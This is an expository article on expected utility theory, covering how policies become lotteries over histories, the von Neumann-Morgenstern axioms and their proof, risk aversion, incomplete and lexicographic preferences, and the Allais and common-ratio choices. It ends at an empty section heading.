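# Expected utility and the preferences over policies it cannot represent

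## Lotteries, policies and what it means to represent a preference

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of how to rank options whose results are uncertain. It assigns a number, the utility, to each possible result and ranks the options by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Economists use it to describe choices about insurance, investment and gambling. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by collecting numerical rewards, uses a closely related method that ranks ways of behaving by their average total reward. But a person or a machine can put every risky option in a definite order that no set of utilities can reproduce through averaging.

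An *outcome* is anything that can result from a choice, such as a sum of money, a state of health or the entire course of a game. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. An even chance of 11 ducats or nothing is a lottery, and so is 5 ducats for certain, which puts all the probability on one outcome. A *mixture* of two lotteries A and B, written pA + (1 − p)B, is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. An even mixture of the two lotteries above pays 5 ducats with probability ½, 11 with probability ¼ and nothing with probability ¼.

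Collapsing a mixture into a single lottery in this way assumes that only the final probabilities matter, not the number of chance stages that produce them. Baccelli (2017), in *Risk attitudes in axiomatic decision theory*, states this assumption explicitly and points to a literature on people who violate it. Nearly everything below assumes it too.

### How a policy becomes a lottery

An artificial agent usually picks actions one after another, with its surroundings responding, rather than picking a lottery from a list. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines an *environment* as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, and the probabilities of the starting state, but not the objective. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take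 in each situation, or the probability of each action. A *history*, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full resulting sequence of actions and states or observations.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* how to turn a policy into a lottery. At every step, the environment determines the probability of the next observation, given everything that has happened so far, and the policy determines the probability of the next action. The product of all these probabilities is the probability of the whole history. Every policy in a given environment therefore amounts to a lottery whose outcomes are histories.

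Suppose a robot mines for two days. Each day it can work a near seam, which yields 2 units of ore for certain, or a deep seam, which yields 6 units with probability ½ and otherwise nothing. One policy is to work the deep seam on the first day, then on the second day work the near seam if it found ore and the deep seam again if it found nothing. This policy's lottery over histories gives "deep, 6 units, near, 2 units" probability 1 × ½ × 1 × 1 = ½, and gives "deep, nothing, deep, 6 units" and "deep, nothing, deep, nothing" probability 1 × ½ × 1 × ½ = ¼ each.

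A *reward* is a number attached to each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along one history. Many papers discount the sum by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Most of the field also uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest transition. If the robot's reward is the day's ore and there is no discounting, the three histories above have returns of 8, 6 and 0, and the lottery over histories becomes a lottery over returns. This can lose detail, because different histories can have the same return. For example, a robot that digs deep on both days has a return of 6 whether it finds ore only on the first day or only on the second.

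| Policy | Returns, with their probabilities | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Near on both days | 4 (1) | 4 |
| Deep on both days | 12 (¼), 6 (½), 0 (¼) | 6 |
| Deep; then near after a find, deep after a failure | 8 (½), 6 (¼), 0 (¼) | 5.5 |
| One coin toss settles the seam for both days | 12 (⅛), 6 (¼), 4 (½), 0 (⅛) | 5 |
| A new coin toss each day | 12 (1/16), 8 (¼), 6 (⅛), 4 (¼), 2 (¼), 0 (1/16) | 5 |

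The two coin-tossing policies have the same expected return but different lotteries, because the single toss doubles both the chance of 12 and the chance of nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites such differences as the reason some algorithms learn the whole distribution of returns and not only its mean.

The single toss is the even mixture of "near on both days" and "deep on both days". To carry it out, the robot must repeat its first day's choice on the second day, so it needs a memory. Bowling and colleagues allow policies that depend on everything that has happened so far, while Subramani and colleagues admit only policies that look at the current state. A policy of the second kind cannot produce this mixture unless the state records the first day's choice. A result about "all policies" can therefore apply to a larger set of policies in one paper than in another.

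Bowling and colleagues state goals as preferences over lotteries of histories, without mentioning any environment. The environment only limits which of those lotteries an agent can bring about, and the preference between two policies follows from the preference between the lotteries they produce. When the interaction never ends, they cut the histories off at step n and require the preference to hold for every n from some point on. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) counts this separation of goals from the environment's mechanics among the advantages of expected utility, especially when the environment is complex or unknown.

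### What "represent" can mean

In *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, Wakker (1994) defines a function V as *representing* a preference if V(P) ≥ V(Q) exactly when P is at least as good as Q. This is a weak requirement. Baccelli notes that if a preference over money lotteries ranks every pair, has no cycles or sudden jumps, and favours better chances of more money, then each lottery has one *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that is exactly as good as the lottery, and these amounts represent the preference. Theories that reject expected utility also have numerical representations.

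Expected utility also requires the numbers to be assigned to outcomes, as utilities u(x), and the value of a lottery to be their probability-weighted average, V(P) = Σ p(x)u(x). Preferences can be represented this way exactly when they satisfy four axioms due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Reinforcement learning usually also requires the utility of a history to be a sum of rewards. The reward hypothesis is the conjecture that such sums suffice for every goal.

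A function can represent a preference between single histories without representing the preference between lotteries over them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the return to represent both, so a history is better if its return is higher, and a distribution of histories is better if its expected return is higher. The second criterion is a substantive assumption, because the return and its square root rank the mining robot's histories in the same order, but their averages can rank its policies differently.

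Papers also differ on how much of an ordering a reward has to get right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require it to capture the whole ordering of policies. Training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank correctly the imperfect policies that training does find. They point out that requiring only the desired policy to come out best would be almost trivial, because some Markov reward achieves this for any policy that picks one fixed action in each state.

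*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid containing a goal and a fire to show what is lost when a preference specifies only the best behaviour. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the start. The paper also considers an intermediate requirement, a set of acceptable policies. Whether a reward can express such a set may depend on whether the acceptable policies must all be exactly optimal or only better than the rest. In one example, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies exactly optimal makes the fourth optimal as well. If the acceptable policies need only beat the fourth, a slightly lower reward for the second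 action is enough.

The last ambiguity concerns the environment, since a reward may reproduce an ordering in one environment and fail in another. Suppose each state can be reached by only one route, so that the environment forms a tree. The current state then determines the whole history, and a reward on the final step can be any function of the total that the designer likes. Skalse and Abate concede this case but give it little weight, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the same reward would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. That seems right for agents meant to learn in unknown environments. For a fixed and well-understood task, it may be enough for the reward to represent the preference in that one environment.

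### Risk aversion as a curved utility

Skalse and Abate give an example in which a cautious preference seems natural. One policy reliably achieves a reward of 5, and the other achieves 11 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected value, 5.5 against 5. But if the utility of an amount is its square root, the sure 5 has the higher expected utility, √5 ≈ 2.24 against ½ × √11 + ½ × √0 ≈ 1.66. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount with the same utility, is then 2.75, half of its expected value.

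The square root does this because it is *concave*, meaning each further unit adds less utility than the one before. Going from 5 to 11 therefore adds less utility than going from 5 to 0 removes. Economists call an agent *risk averse* if it always prefers a lottery's expected value for certain to the lottery itself. Under expected utility, a concave u makes an agent risk averse.

The idea goes back to a 1738 Latin paper by Daniel Bernoulli, published in English as Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal probability. He thought the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. The ticket's expected value is the same for both men, so it cannot determine how much the ticket is worth to each. Bernoulli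 proposed averaging utilities instead of ducats. He assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. Under this assumption, even a fair bet leaves a person worse off in expected utility. If someone with 100 ducats stakes 50 on an even chance, their position is worth √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, a loss of about 13. Someone who starts with 200 ducats loses only about 6 by making the same bet.

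Bernoulli was inspired by a puzzle from his cousin Nicolas. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 1 ducat if that happens on the first throw, doubling with each additional throw. Each possible throw adds half a ducat to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, but no sensible person would pay even 20 ducats to play. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth about 4 ducats to a player who owns 100. Gabriel Cramer had reached a similar answer in 1728 by using the square root of the prize as its utility, which values the game at about 2.9 ducats.

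Wealth also affects choices under square-root utility. Adding 100 to every payment in the choice between 5 and the gamble gives the sure option a utility of √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble an expected utility of ½√111 + ½√100 ≈ 10.27, so the agent now prefers the gamble. An agent with a concave utility over its total return may thus need to know how much it has already collected to decide whether a risk is worth taking.

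The ranking of policies also depends on which quantity the curve is applied to. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of workers who handle toxic substances. Some harm depends on the dose in a single day, some on the total over a month, and some on the average over many months. For the mining robot, taking the square root of the two-day total favours the deep seam on both days over the near one, 2.09 to 2. Taking the square root of each day's ore and then adding favours the near seam, 2.83 to 2.45. Taking the square root of the expected return ranks policies just as the expected return does, so applying the curve there adds no caution.

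### Outcomes or probabilities

An agent can also be risk averse without a curved utility for money. The economist Menahem Yaari's *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987) replaces the usual condition on mixtures of probabilities with one on mixtures of payments. The resulting theory, as EconPort's *The Dual Theory* summarises it, is linear in payoffs and non-linear in probabilities, the reverse of expected utility. For example, suppose an agent values a lottery at its lowest payment, plus each step up to a higher payment multiplied by the *square* of the chance of getting at least that higher payment. The gamble on 11 or nothing is then worth ¼ × 11 = 2.75, the same as its certainty equivalent under the square-root utility. The two rules agree on every lottery that pays either a single prize or nothing. Observing that an agent is risk averse does not reveal which rule it follows, and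 Baccelli makes the general point that risk aversion alone does not separate expected utility from its rivals.

Expected utility lets outcomes take any values, but it must average them using the probabilities as they stand. This restriction does not amount to allowing feelings about money while ruling out feelings about risk. Yaari complained that expected utility leaves these two "forever bonded together", and Wakker favours theories with a separate component for the attitude to probabilities. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, reply that the curve of an ordinary utility function can combine a diminishing value of money with a dislike of risk for its own sake. If they are right, expected utility can accommodate more psychology than its critics allowed, though the mathematical restriction is unchanged.

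Under both rules, 2.75 for certain is as good as the gamble on 11 or nothing, but the rules differ once each option is mixed, half and half, with 11 for certain. Under the square-root utility, the two mixtures are still equally good, at 2.49 each. Under the squared probabilities, the mixture that contains the sure 2.75 is worth 4.81 and the one that contains the gamble is worth 6.19. No utility function can make the original options equally good and the mixtures unequal, because averaging with the true probabilities adds the same amount to both sides.

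## How the axioms lead to expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from an ordering of lotteries and does not assume utilities. If the ordering satisfies their four axioms, each outcome can be assigned a utility so that ranking lotteries by expected utility gives the same ordering.

### The four axioms

A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means it strictly prefers A, and A ∼ B means it is indifferent between them, so A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

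*Completeness* requires that A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both, for every pair of lotteries A and B. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies it for that pair, but someone who cannot compare a job near their parents with a job abroad does not. A small bonus helps to distinguish indifference from indecision. If a coin is added to the apple, the first person will prefer the apple, but the second may remain undecided even if one job pays an extra hundred pounds a year.

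*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice must prefer tea to juice.

*Continuity* requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. If a traveller prefers the fast train to the slow bus, and the bus to being stranded, then some gamble between the train and being stranded is exactly as good to them as the bus for certain. The axiom seems harder to accept when C is death. People risk death to save money when they cross a busy road to reach a cheaper shop, though many of them would deny that any gain in money could justify a risk of dying.

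*Independence* requires that, for every lottery C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with two coins that each land heads with probability p. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Under Independence, anyone who prefers the apple to the banana must prefer to flip the apple coin, whatever the value of p.

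Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives the usual argument for this. Suppose a person chooses before the toss. If the coin lands tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it lands heads, the person again faces a choice between an apple and a banana and has no reason to choose differently. The argument is about how people ought to choose, but Machina observes that it also did much to persuade economists that expected utility describes how people do choose.

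The words "exactly when" in the independence axiom rule out some preferences that no utility function fits. Suppose a contestant wants a prize for certain and regards every lottery that might miss it as no better than having no chance at all. These preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy continuity as stated above. They also satisfy half of independence, because mixing can turn a preference into a tie but never reverses it. No utility function fits them, because expected utility would rank a 99 per cent chance of the prize above a 1 per cent chance, while the contestant ranks them equally. The other half of the axiom excludes this case by allowing two mixtures to tie only if the original lotteries tie. A stricter form of continuity would also exclude it.

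### Building the utilities

Suppose a competition has three possible results: a week by the sea, a weekend in the city, or staying at home. The entrant likes the sea best and home least. Set u(sea) = 1 and u(home) = 0.

By continuity, there is some probability p at which the entrant is indifferent between the city for certain and a gamble that gives the sea with probability p and home otherwise. If p is 0.6, we set u(city) = 0.6.

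Only one chance can play this role, because a higher chance of the sea is always strictly better. For example, a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the sea and one with a 0.6 chance, both with home otherwise, share nine tenths of their probability, 0.6 on the sea and 0.3 on home. The remaining tenth goes to the sea in the first lottery and to home in the second. The entrant prefers the sea to home, so independence makes the first lottery better.

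Now take two lotteries, P and Q.

| Lottery | Sea | City | Home | Chance of the sea after replacing the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.56 |

P is a mixture that gives the city with probability 0.5 and something else otherwise. The entrant finds the city exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of the sea, so by independence, replacing the city with that gamble leaves P exactly as good as before. The result is a two-stage lottery that ends only at the sea or at home, and multiplying out the stages gives a 0.60 chance of the sea. The same replacement in Q gives 0.56. The entrant prefers a higher chance of the sea, so by transitivity P ≻ Q.

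The last column also gives the expected utility of each lottery. For example, 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.60. With more outcomes, the proof replaces each intermediate one in turn, and the resulting chance of the best outcome is Σ p(x)u(x). The utility of an outcome is therefore the probability at which the agent would exchange it for a chance of the best outcome. The proof doesn't require the agent to calculate averages or have any numbers in mind.

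The theorem first appeared in 1947, for a finite set of outcomes. It extends to infinitely many outcomes if each lottery involves only finitely many of them, which is how Bowling and colleagues apply it to histories. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) state a version that also covers lotteries spread over infinitely many outcomes. This version uses a stricter continuity axiom and always produces a bounded utility. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility is unbounded. If the prizes in his cousin's coin game grew fast enough, even their expected logarithm would be infinite, so logarithmic utility can rank only lotteries for which that expectation is finite.

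Economists measure utilities in practice by a similar procedure. In the method Machina describes, the chance stays fixed at ½ and the person names sure amounts. If u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, the sure amount that the person finds as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing has utility ½. A person with square-root utility would name 25. The same person would then name 6.25 (utility ¼) for an even chance of 25 or nothing, and 56.25 (utility ¾) for an even chance of 100 or 25.

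The answers can also show that an agent does not maximise expected utility. The squared-probability rule from the previous section gives the same answers to the first two questions, 25 and 6.25, but it values an even chance of 100 or 25 at only 43.75. If 43.75 had utility ¾ and 6.25 had utility ¼, an even chance of these two amounts would be worth 25, but the rule values it at about 15.6.

### The converse, and how far the utilities are fixed

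Any ordering that has an expected utility representation satisfies independence, and the proof takes two lines. Let a(x) and c(x) be the probabilities that lotteries A and C give to outcome x. Then

V(pA + (1 − p)C) = Σ [p a(x) + (1 − p) c(x)] u(x) = pV(A) + (1 − p)V(C).

Write the same equation for B and subtract. The terms in C cancel, which leaves

V(pA + (1 − p)C) − V(pB + (1 − p)C) = p[V(A) − V(B)].

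Since p is positive, both sides have the same sign, so the mixtures rank in the same order as A and B. The other axioms also follow. Any two numbers can be compared, and their order has no cycles. If V(A) > V(C), the probability that continuity requires is [V(B) − V(C)] / [V(A) − V(C)].

The proof assumes nothing about u, so a single violation of independence rules out every utility function. If the outcomes are histories, u can depend on every detail of a history, and a sum of rewards is a special case. So if someone prefers one policy to another but reverses the preference when both are mixed with the same third policy in the same proportion, no reward function, however complex, can represent that ordering through its expected total.

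Adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes every average in the same way, so the ordering of the gambles stays the same. No other change to the utilities preserves the ordering. If v is another utility function that fits the entrant's preferences, it must make the city as good as its equivalent gamble, so v(city) = 0.6 v(sea) + 0.4 v(home). The values of the sea and home therefore determine the city's value. Temperature scales can vary in the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero point and in the size of a degree. It makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another on such a scale, but the ratio of two differences is meaningful. The difference in utility between home and the city is 1.5 times the difference between the city and the sea on every scale that fits the entrant's preferences.

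HET Website's *The Early Debates* points out that the square of expected utility orders lotteries the same way as expected utility does. This holds whenever utilities are not negative. Squaring the utilities of the outcomes before averaging does not preserve the ordering. P would score 0.48 and Q 0.536, so the preference would reverse.

### The probability triangle

With three fixed outcomes, two probabilities determine a lottery, so every lottery is a point on a flat diagram. The horizontal axis shows the chance of the worst outcome, and the vertical axis shows the chance of the best. The middle outcome gets the remaining probability. The possible lotteries fill a right-angled triangle. Its bottom left corner is the middle outcome for certain, its bottom right corner the worst, and its top corner the best. Points further up and to the left are better.

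An indifference line joins lotteries that are equally good. Under expected utility, each step to the right along such a line requires a rise of

[u(middle) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(middle)]

times the length of the step. This slope contains no probabilities, so it is the same everywhere in the triangle, and the indifference lines are straight and parallel. For the competition entrant the slope is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Lottery P is at the point (0.2, 0.3) and Q at (0.4, 0.5). Moving from P to Q adds 0.2 to the chance of staying at home, which would require an extra 0.3 chance of the sea in compensation. Q offers only 0.2 more, so it lies below the line through P.

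Independence also implies directly that the indifference curves in the triangle are parallel straight lines. If A ∼ B, any mixture of A and B is as good as B, so all the lotteries on the segment between them are equally good and the curve is straight. Mixing both A and B with a lottery C in the same proportion gives a shorter segment parallel to the first. By independence, the ends of this new segment are also equally good, so the indifference curves in different parts of the triangle are parallel.

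Steeper indifference lines mean more risk aversion. Take outcomes of 0, 5 and 11. Lines of equal expected value have a slope of 5/6, or about 0.83, and the indifference lines of square-root utility have a slope of about 2.07. To accept the same added chance of 0, an agent with square-root utility needs about two and a half times as much added chance of 11 as a risk-neutral agent does, and this rate is the same everywhere in the triangle. The squared-probability rule produces curves instead. They are vertical along the bottom edge, where a first small chance of 11 adds almost no value, and at any given chance of 0 they are flatter higher up.

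### Giving up completeness, continuity or transitivity

Robert Aumann considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard for rational choice. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version of the theory without it. The aim, as Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, was to find a single utility function that gives A a higher average than B whenever A ≻ B, and the same average whenever A ∼ B. The converse can fail, because the function also ranks pairs that the agent cannot compare. Aumann (1964) published a correction because one of the theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

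A set of utility functions can represent an incomplete preference exactly. One lottery is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Suppose the entrant cannot say whether the city is worth a 0.3 chance of the sea, a 0.6 chance or something in between. If the city is worth 0.6, P has an expected utility of 0.60 and Q has 0.56. If it is worth 0.3, P has 0.45 and Q has 0.53. The utility functions disagree, so the entrant cannot rank P and Q. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that any preference satisfying the remaining axioms, with a suitable form of continuity, can be represented this way. The result covers any finite set of outcomes and many infinite ones.

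This unanimity rule leaves open what the agent should do when the functions disagree. Evren points out that maximising one function from the set is not always safe. If the entrant's range for the city were 0.5 to 0.6, P would be strictly better than Q, but the function that assigns the city 0.5 would score both at 0.55. An agent that maximised only this function might therefore choose Q. A utility function of the kind Aumann sought would rule out this mistake, because it always gives a strictly preferred option a higher score.

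Without continuity, a single number for each outcome may not be enough to represent the agent's preferences. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that the other three axioms lead to a list of utilities for each outcome, in order of priority. The agent compares options by the expected value of the first entry, and looks at the next entry only if the first is tied. Such an ordering is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary.

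*Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives a simple case in which two entries are enough. Suppose one outcome is so unsafe that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. Take two safe lotteries, A ≻ B. Mixing A with even a one in a billion chance of the unsafe outcome makes it worse than B. No mixture of A and the unsafe outcome is exactly as good as B, so continuity fails. The first entry can then be minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, and the second an ordinary expected utility. The paper extends this to decisions made step by step, with a list of rewards at each step. In its example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but pursues the reward where both routes are equally safe.

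The drawback of such an ordering is that the second entry matters only in exact ties. An agent that estimates risk to many decimal places will rarely find a tie, so it will sacrifice any amount of reward for a negligible gain in safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) nevertheless argues that AI assistants need both kinds of departure from the standard theory. If people must choose between answers they cannot compare, they may choose differently on different days, and a system that learns from those choices will treat the inconsistency as irrationality. The paper also argues that obeying an instruction to shut down should rank above any amount of success at the task, which requires a lexicographic ordering.

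Hara and colleagues represent preferences that may violate transitivity with groups of utility functions, each of which ranks lotteries by their average utility. A is at least as good as B exactly when every group contains at least one function that ranks A at least as high. Majority voting is an example. If there are three utility functions and every pair of them forms a group, A is at least as good as B exactly when at least two of the three rank it at least as high, and majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Hara and colleagues found that such a representation exists for every preference that satisfies independence and treats each lottery as at least as good as itself, even if completeness, transitivity and continuity all fail, so the averaging comes from independence.

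### Only the final probabilities count

The proof multiplied out the entrant's chances, which reduced a two-stage lottery to a single-stage one. This step, the *reduction of compound lotteries*, relies on the assumption that only the final probabilities matter. Most statements of the theorem build in this assumption by defining preferences over probability distributions.

A patient might reasonably reject it. Suppose one test gives bad news with probability ¼. Another procedure uses two tests, each with a ½ chance of a bad result, and the patient receives bad news only if both are bad. The final probabilities are the same, but the second procedure may involve a week of dread after the first result. One remedy is to count the dread as part of the outcome, so that the two procedures no longer have the same outcomes. Histories already do some of this because they record what the agent observed,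 but they leave out the agent's private coin tosses. Suppose the mining robot either tosses a coin for both days in advance, or tosses it on the first morning and repeats its choice the next day. Its histories have the same probabilities either way, so no preference over lotteries of histories can rank one procedure above the other.

*Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the dispute over independence between the statistician Leonard Savage and the economist Maurice Allais could instead be about reduction and transitivity. Someone can accept the coin-toss argument for independence and still object to treating a two-stage lottery as if it had one stage.

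### How independence came into the open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed independence without listing it among their axioms, as Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995). The original theory mixed "utilities", which were in effect classes of equally good lotteries, instead of the lotteries themselves. That makes sense only if replacing a lottery with an equally good one never changes the value of a mixture, which is a form of independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared mixing to adding masses. Experiments confirm that replacing one of two joined objects with another of equal mass leaves the total mass unchanged, but they do not confirm the corresponding claim about lotteries.

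The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first explicit statements of the axiom in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and neither claimed it as a discovery. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) used letters and personal recollections to argue that Nash probably reached it on his own. Norman Dalkey had already explained the hidden assumption in a little-noticed paper of 1949, and Edmond Malinvaud published the explanation in 1952. Many later writers credited Paul Samuelson instead, and HET Website still names him as an independent discoverer. Fishburn and Wakker regard this as a mistake, since Samuelson said he had learned of the axiom from Marschak.

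Moscati (2016) recounts in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* that Samuelson was at first a severe critic of expected utility. Letters between Samuelson, Savage, Marschak and Milton Friedman in 1950 changed his mind and also led Savage to revise his reasons for supporting the theory. Savage and Friedman had thought it enough to assume that a mixture is never better than its better part or worse than its worse part. Samuelson convinced Savage that this assumption was too weak. Savage persuaded Samuelson that independence was reasonable, at first with an argument about bets that an inconsistent person could be led to accept.

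Samuelson later found a reason to accept independence that he liked better. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, so the value of one good can depend on another. But a lottery gives only one of its possible results. Nobody ends up with both the apple and the chocolate, so the chocolate cannot make the apple more or less useful. This removes one reason for violating independence, though a person might still care about what they could have had.

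### The sure-thing principle

Savage wanted a theory for cases in which nobody supplies the probabilities, such as elections and horse races. In his framework, a person chooses among *acts*, each of which gives an outcome for every possible state of the world. The *sure-thing principle* requires that the choice between two acts not depend on states in which both give the same outcome. Fishburn and Wakker illustrate it with a race between three horses.

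| Winner | Bet f | Bet g | Bet f′ | Bet g′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse 1 | $3 | $3 | $4 | $4 |
| Horse 2 | $0 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Horse 3 | $7 | $5 | $7 | $5 |

Suppose bets f and g pay the same amount if horse 1 wins, and f′ and g′ differ from them only in what that shared amount is. Under the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′. The bettor needs no probabilities to apply the principle, but the choice must not change the chances of the states. A student might prefer a night out to revision if sure to pass, and also if sure to fail, but going out may affect whether the student passes.

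With three or more states that matter, the principle and the usual assumptions about ordering and continuity yield a sum of separate functions, V₁(outcome if horse 1 wins) + V₂(outcome if horse 2 wins) + V₃(outcome if horse 3 wins). The functions can have different shapes, so this sum is not yet expected utility. For instance, an umbrella may be valuable if it rains and a nuisance if it does not. Savage added further conditions, including that the value of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs. Each function then becomes a probability multiplied by a common utility, and both the probabilities and the utilities come from the person's preferences.

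If the probabilities are known and only final probabilities matter, the sure-thing principle is equivalent to independence. Fishburn and Wakker show this by dividing the states into n equally likely events. Swapping the outcomes of two events leaves the lottery, and therefore the value of the act, unchanged. The functions attached to the events can then differ only by constants, so the sum becomes an average of a single utility function, with weight 1/n on each event. Finer divisions and continuity extend the result to all probabilities.

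## The Allais choices and why no utility function fits them

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices in which many people's answers violate independence. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) gives the original prizes as 100 and 500 million French francs, but later accounts often use 1 and 5 million dollars. The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D.

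| Lottery | Chance of 5 million | Chance of 1 million | Chance of nothing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 million |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 1.39 million |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.11 million |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.5 million |

Many people choose A and D. B might pay more than A, but it carries a 1 per cent chance of paying nothing, while A guarantees a fortune. C and D will both probably pay nothing, so a prize five times as large seems well worth a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower.

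Under expected utility, choosing A over B requires u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.89 u(1m) + 0.01 u(0). Subtracting 0.89 u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing D over C requires 0.10 u(5m) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m) + 0.89 u(0). Subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves

0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m).

No utility function u can satisfy both inequalities, however curved it is. If u(0) = 0 and u(5m) = 1, an agent chooses A and C when u(1m) is above 10/11, and B and D when it is below. With square-root utility, u(1m) is about 0.45, so the agent chooses B and D. An agent with logarithmic utility also chooses B and D, unless their initial wealth is less than about ten cents.

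This pattern is the *common consequence effect*. Let G be a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. A can be written as a 0.11 chance of 1 million and a 0.89 chance of 1 million, and B replaces the first million with G. C and D are the same as A and B, respectively, except that the 0.89 chance pays nothing. Independence requires both choices to follow the preference between a sure million and G. The argument assumes that only final probabilities matter, and Mongin suggests that even rewriting A this way may not be neutral, since it splits a certainty into two chances.

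### The common ratio problem

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses a related problem from a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Subjects chose between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. Most took the certain $3,000 in the first choice and the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 in the second.

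Set u(0) = 0. The first answer requires u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). The second requires 0.20 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000), and multiplying by four gives 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000), the opposite inequality.

The second choice divides every chance of winning in the first by four, which is why economists call this reversal the *common ratio effect*. Each lottery in the second pair gives a ¼ chance of playing its counterpart in the first pair and a ¾ chance of nothing, so the reversal violates independence. With square-root utility, the $3,000 option has the higher expected utility in both choices.

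### Indifference lines that fan out

The probability triangle plots the chance of the worst outcome on the horizontal axis and the chance of the best on the vertical. Allais's lotteries are at A (0, 0), B (0.01, 0.10), C (0.89, 0) and D (0.90, 0.10). Moving from A to B or from C to D adds 0.01 to the chance of nothing and 0.10 to the chance of 5 million, so the segments AB and CD both have a slope of 10. If the slope of the indifference lines is above 10, the agent rejects both moves, and if it is below 10, the agent accepts both. Because the indifference lines are parallel, their slope cannot be above 10 in one place and below 10 in another.

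The common ratio problem has the same geometry in its own triangle. The sure $3,000 is at (0, 0) and the 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is at (0.2, 0.8). The other two lotteries are at (0.75, 0) and (0.8, 0.2). The segment joining the lotteries in each pair has a slope of 4.

To produce the usual answers, indifference lines must be steep near the left-hand corner and flatter towards the right. Machina called this pattern *fanning out*, because the lines spread like the ribs of a fan. For example, suppose an agent scores each lottery by

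(chance of the best outcome + 2) / (chance of the worst outcome + 0.1).

Lotteries with the same score lie on a straight line, and all these lines, if extended, would meet at the point (−0.1, −2) outside the triangle. A scores 20 and B about 19.1, while C scores 2.02 and D 2.10. In the common ratio problem, the first pair of lotteries scores 20 and 9.3, and the second pair 2.35 and 2.44. The formula produces both reversals, and the agent is more averse to risk when its prospects are good. Two choices do not show that the lines are straight or that they fan out everywhere. Curves that are steep enough on the left and flat enough on the right would also fit the choices.

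### Allais's case for the choices

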